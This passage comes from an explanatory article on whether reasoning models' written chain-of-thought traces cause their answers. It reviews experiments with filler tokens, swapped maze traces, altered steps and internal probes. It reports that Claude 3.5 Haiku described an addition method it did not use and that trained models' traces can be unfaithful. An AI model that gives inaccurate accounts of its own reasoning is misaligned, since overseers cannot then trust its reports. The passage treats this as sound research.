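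The researchers then turned the patterns they had found in successful traces into instructions and added them to the prompt. The five most capable models gained 5.3 points on average, while the five weakest lost 3.6. The largest gain for the capable models, 18.8 points, was on dilemmas. That figure is doubtful, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the instructions and the reference answers for questions without a definite solution, so the instructions may have made the answers more like Claude's without making them better. On logical problems, probably the type closest to planning puzzles, the instructions lowered accuracy by an average of 5.7 points across all 15 models.

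## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A trace full of careful checks does not prove that the model reasoned. Suppose a trace for the three-block problem says that C is now on the table, so A is clear, and a correct plan follows. If that sentence helped to produce the plan, changing it should change the plan. But this would not show that the sentence describes what the network computed at that point. The plan might depend on the sentence even though the model produced the sentence by a method the trace never mentions. The trace might also describe the model's method accurately but have no effect on the plan.

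### Why writing helps at all

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Qwen3 32B has 64. Each layer builds on the results of the layer below, so a model that answers at once can perform at most 64 layers of dependent computation, however hard the question is. Writing a token removes this limit, because the token chosen at the top layer goes back in at the bottom. With $L$ layers and $T$ tokens of working, the longest possible chain of dependent layers grows from $L$ to

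$$L(T+1).$$

For Qwen3 32B, 1,000 tokens of working raise it from 64 to about 64,000.

Suppose a model is given a row of five cups and a long list of swaps, and must say where each cup ends up. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues mention a problem of this kind in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). Theorists widely believe that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it for lists of every length. But if the model writes down the order of the cups after each swap, it only has to apply one swap at a time to the latest line. Li and colleagues prove that transformers with enough intermediate steps can do this. Keeping track of blocks through a long plan is a similar task.

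The number of written steps also affects which problems a transformer can solve. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that letting a transformer write a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the question's length adds little to what it can compute. Many step-by-step problems seem to need a number proportional to the length itself. They warn that their positive results concern what a transformer could compute with the right parameters, and don't show that training will find them.

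These proofs don't require the steps to be readable. A model could record the order of the cups in any code it can decode later. *State over Tokens* (2025) therefore recommends treating the tokens as storage for a computation's state rather than as English text. Some experiments support this. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that models still did well on calculations when their traces contained only numbers and symbols. Replacing each written number with a single special token slightly improved results on multiplication, but worsened them on problems with larger numbers to store.

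### Dots and swapped traces

A more extreme test replaces the written reasoning with dots. The language models of 2022 gained nothing from printing dots before an answer, but in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers that did. One task was to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. The models could learn it with dots before the answer but not without them. Each dot gives the network another position at which to calculate, so it can check many triples in parallel.

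It was hard to train models to make use of the dots. The training data had to include worked solutions whose parts could be calculated in parallel. When each step in the solutions instead depended on the one before, the dots brought no benefit on lists of 12 or 14 items.

Large models can also use filler without special training, but the gains are modest. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested two open models on questions that required intermediate values, which the models had no room to write down. On one task, 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%. Counting to 50 raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as one would expect, since the network can't process a question before receiving it.

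But dots can't replace a record of the cups. A dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so it carries nothing from the top layer back to the bottom. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) describes this as the difference between wider and deeper computation, and *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that a transformer with filler can still solve only problems that a fixed number of parallel steps can solve. If a problem needs a long series of dependent steps, the tokens must carry information about those steps, though not necessarily in a form that people can read.

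The best-known experiment against reading traces literally comes from Kambhampati's group. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes of 30 by 30 squares. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how the search algorithm A* had explored it, and the resulting path. Each line of the record listed a square, its distance from the start and its estimated distance to the goal, so a program could check the models' own traces line by line. For a second set of models, the researchers shuffled the records so that each maze came with its correct path but another maze's search record.

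| Mazes in training | Traces in training | Solved, same kind of maze | Solved, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 0% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid search record, yet they did as well as the others or better. Reinforcement learning raised the score of the random-walls model trained on correct traces from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%.

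This is strong evidence that a model can benefit from a trace whose apparent meaning has nothing to do with the problem. It doesn't show that ordinary models ignore their traces, because the traces were swapped in the training data, and a model trained only on irrelevant traces has to find the path some other way. Testing whether a model trained on correct traces uses them would require altering a trace while that model is solving a maze.

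Some of the group's own figures suggest that the model does use its traces. For the model trained on correct traces from mazes without loops, 97.7% of the correct paths on that kind of maze came with a completely valid trace. The checker also rejects a trace if its path differs from the submitted one, so a valid trace should guarantee a correct path. Validity and correctness therefore agreed on about 98% of these mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues hold that they should have agreed every time, but that standard is severe because one illegal operation among thousands of tokens makes a trace invalid. Agreement was weaker on a harder test with longer searches than any in training, where only about half of the correct paths came with a valid trace.

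Models trained on a mixture of correct and swapped traces did worse than models trained on either kind alone. The researchers conclude that traces need to be consistent rather than correct. Another possible explanation is that models learn to read the path off a correct trace, which they can't rely on when many of their training traces are about another maze.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use these results to support their group's objection to calling intermediate tokens "thinking". They don't deny that traces help models or that some passages make sense, but they argue that any sense the traces make may be an accident of imitating human text, so users shouldn't rely on it. In an experiment they cite from their own group, people who saw a trace or its summary became more likely to accept wrong answers. They recommend checking the solution instead, which is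 sound advice for plans.

The paper also argues, less convincingly, that a written "aha" can't mark a sudden change inside the model, because the model has no internal state to change and its next step differs only by one more token of context. The text so far does determine everything the network computes next, but one token can change that computation a great deal. Experiments are needed to show whether "aha" does so.

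### Removing and altering steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured the effect of each step in the traces of open reasoning models on mathematics problems. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, made the model answer immediately afterwards, and recorded how far the probability of its original final answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. If $p_1$ is the probability with the original step and $p_0$ the probability with the changed one, the step's score is

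$$\mathrm{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(|p_1 - p_0|_{\text{earlier steps intact}} + |p_1 - p_0|_{\text{earlier steps altered}}\Big).$$

The researchers call a step decorative if its score is at most 0.005, meaning that changing it moves the probability by no more than half a percentage point on average. Nearly 60% of the steps were decorative in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of these steps were presented as checks of an earlier result, which fits the finding that most reflection only confirms a first answer.

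The measure probably understates how much some steps matter, because the model has to answer straight after the step being tested. The first line of a long calculation may be essential, but a model that has to answer at that point will fail whether the line is right or wrong, so the line gets a low score. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tended to score higher.

They also deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps, and accuracy barely fell. That shows that the finished text contained much that the model no longer needed, perhaps because later lines repeated earlier results. It doesn't show that the model could have written the later lines without the earlier ones. A small training experiment bears on this more directly. After training on 300 shortened traces, a 30-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy of 88% on one benchmark while its average trace shrank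 from 732 to 488 tokens. It could therefore do without about a third of its usual text. (The paper gives the saving as 66%, but that is the share that remained.)

Another approach is to alter a trace and let the model continue from it. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on problems that all nine could solve. They cut each trace at one of five points and made one of seven changes, including a wrong step, an invented fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and a rewording of everything so far. The model then continued eight times from the altered trace. In most settings, the majority of continuations reached the correct answer on nearly all problems, and the strongest models stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps in one trace.

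The way the models recovered suggests that the content of a trace matters, although recovery itself would also be expected if the content hardly mattered. In one problem about a two-digit number, the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying such numbers by nine. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the correct equation. After a paragraph about slavery and the American Civil War, it wrote that the passage had nothing to do with its problem. Expressions of doubt became much more common after errors and noise, but only slightly more common after a harmless step from another model. Reaching the right answer after a false step doesn't by itself show that a model ignores its trace, because the model may have detected the error.

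Rewording a trace without changing its meaning did more damage than inserting errors. The rewording removed most expressions of doubt, the models continued in the same confident tone, and their traces became shorter and less accurate. Adding the word "Wait" after an alteration often helped. On logic problems, it raised the recovery rate by 20 points when an unrelated train of thought had interrupted the trace near the start.

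The answer seems to depend more on the written reasoning when the problem is harder. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) changed one step in correct solutions by Gemma 2 9B, an open model from 2024 without reasoning training, and had the model continue from there. The change led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on primary-school arithmetic, 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on a collection of harder reasoning tasks. Apparently, the model can work out the answer to an easy problem again from the question, but has to build on its written steps to solve a hard one.

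Jia and Mu attribute almost all of the variation to difficulty, but their figures suggest that the type of change matters too. On multi-step arithmetic, a wrong number led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases, while verbal changes such as a false analogy did so in less than a quarter. One would expect this difference if a trace mainly stores results. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces was much less likely to follow the errors, which fits the recoveries that von Recum and colleagues observed.

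In one planning system, the answer has to depend on the written text because the model sees nothing else. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, trained small transformers to solve Blocksworld in a loop. At each turn the model receives a short passage giving the current arrangement and the goal. It writes the next action, the new arrangement and a pointer to the passage it should read next. A false statement about where a block stands would therefore affect every later turn. The system solved more than 99% of new problems. This shows that a transformer can plan by relying on the meaning of its notes. But the designers chose the format and taught the model the familiar method of unstacking everything first, so the result does not show that reasoning models rely on their notes in this way without such design and training.

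### Trace length and difficulty

If a trace records a search, harder problems should need longer traces. Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan on the Blocksworld problems it solved, whether the problems had tall towers or many towers. They interpret this linear relationship between plan length and token use as evidence that the model simulates the problem step by step. Google's summaries of the traces also appear to show step-by-step work. For example, to reach block 3, the model lists the seven blocks above it from top to bottom and then plans to remove them in that order.

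The linear relationship between token count and plan length is good evidence that the model did work in proportion to the length of the plan. It is weaker evidence of search, because these problems hardly needed search, and writing out a plan and checking it once or twice would also use a fixed number of tokens per action. Failed attempts tended to use more tokens than successful ones, so token count reflected difficulty as well as plan length. Bohnet and colleagues had no access to the model's activations, and they leave open whether it also has some internal representation of the towers.

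In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues found that the token use of OpenAI's o1-preview rose with plan length on the Mystery version of Blocksworld, but not as they expected on another set of problems, perhaps because of the suspected cap on its reasoning. The model took an average of 40 seconds on ordinary problems, 83 seconds with the Mystery names and 111 seconds with random ones. A classical planner took about a quarter of a second on each version, so the model's extra time was due to the unfamiliar wording rather than a larger search.

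The maze experiments separate unfamiliarity from difficulty more clearly. On the kind of maze it had trained on, the model without loops wrote longer traces when A*'s traces were longer. On mazes with random walls, the correlation between the two lengths was close to zero. When the researchers removed all the walls, so that almost any route would work, the model solved 5 of 100 mazes and often kept writing until it reached the length limit. A long trace may therefore mean that a problem is hard, or only that it is unfamiliar to the model. Gemini's regular token use, seen in one model on one familiar domain, doesn't show that trace length measures effort in general.

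### Inside the network

Researchers can also look for reasoning in a network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. A probe, like the one trained on planning questions, may pick up information that the model doesn't use. A stronger method is to change the activations and see whether the output changes accordingly.

A model can learn to track a changing state without writing it down. The classic example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without being told the rules or shown a board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the model's creators could read the whole board from its activations. When they edited this internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board rather than on the real one.

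In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Before the model answered "Austin", its representation of Texas became active. When the researchers replaced this with the representation of California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had made a two-step inference without writing the middle step, and memorised text about Dallas couldn't explain why its answer changed to Sacramento.

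The researchers also found a simple form of planning. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". The word "rabbit" was already active before the model began the second line. When they suppressed it, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The chosen rhyme therefore shaped the words leading up to it.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word causes it to write both that word and text that prepares for it. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" rather than "a" because "accountant" comes next. Only the 14-billion-parameter model did this reliably, and switching off its representation of "accountant"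 made it more likely to choose the wrong article. In rhyming couplets, the larger models often represented a rhyming word early but seldom wrote the line to lead up to it.

Other work also suggests that models look ahead only where a task calls for it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tried to predict upcoming tokens from the activations of three models as they wrote ordinary text. Eight tokens ahead, its predictions were no better than guesses based on how common each word is.

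Planning within a single line is very different from planning 200 actions. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Abulhair Saparov and colleagues studied a task closer to planning. They trained small transformers to find routes through networks of one-way links, then reconstructed the method the models had learned. The models kept a set of reachable points for every point in parallel, and each layer merged these sets. If A leads to B and B leads to C, one layer can record that A leads to C, and the next can join that path to another of the same length. The maximum path length can double with each layer, so six layers could in principle cover 64 links.

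This is real search, although none of it appears as text. But the models had more difficulty learning it as the networks grew, and neither more parameters nor a written chain of thought solved the problem. The finding also suggests that a maze model might use the extra tokens in an irrelevant trace for a parallel search of this kind, but the maze study did not examine the models' internals to check.

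In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested two reasoning models, Qwen3 32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained with reinforcement learning. They used a probe to try to predict the final answer from the model's activations at each point in its reasoning trace. One task was to say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. The probe's accuracy stayed near 50%, the level of chance, until the model had counted the last digit in the trace, and then rose above 90%. Without a trace, the models' answers were no better than chance.

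The late jump is evidence that the trace produced the answer. If the models had known the answer from the start and written the count afterwards to justify it, the probe should have found the answer early. Xu and colleagues describe the result as short-sighted planning, but it is no sign of poor planning, because anyone who counts one digit at a time learns whether the total is even only at the end.

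On easier questions, such as general-knowledge questions, the activations often roughly indicated the answer early in the trace. Much of the text may then only elaborate on an answer the model is already likely to give. Jia and Mu's results fit the same division, since altered steps mattered least where the model could answer without them.

### What a false trace leaves open

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by one method but described another. The model used two parallel paths, one to estimate the size of the sum and one to work out its last digit, and combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Although this description was false, the model had calculated the answer, and its method would also work for sums that were not in its training data.

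People also give false explanations of their own choices. In a 1977 study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the right, then explained their choice by its quality. Such mistakes don't show that people can't reason. Similarly, a false trace is a poor guide to a model's computation, but it is weak evidence about whether that computation was a general method or a familiar template. A faultless trace doesn't prove that the model reasoned either, since it could have reproduced a published solution line by line.

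Training that rewards only the final answer also gives little reason to expect accurate descriptions of the model's reasoning. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, told Quanta Magazine that he doubted whether reinforcement learning encourages such accuracy. On long problems, though, a model has to store intermediate results somewhere, and readable notes are convenient because it has already learned to use them from human text. Its records of where the blocks are may therefore be more reliable than its descriptions of its own reasoning.

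Internal evidence could settle questions that scores can't. Suppose two models solve the same share of Blocksworld problems, but one keeps track of which blocks are clear, while the other has no such representation and follows a template that happens to suit the test. If researchers could find the first model's representation of "A is clear" and change it to "A is covered", the model should add the moves needed to uncover A. The same edit should work when the blocks have random names, which would show that the model uses one method for both versions.

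None of the internal studies above does this for a frontier model working on a PDDL problem. Tracing a computation in detail still takes a lot of work for each example, as Jia and Mu note. It also requires access to the model's parameters, which only the developers have for the leading closed models.
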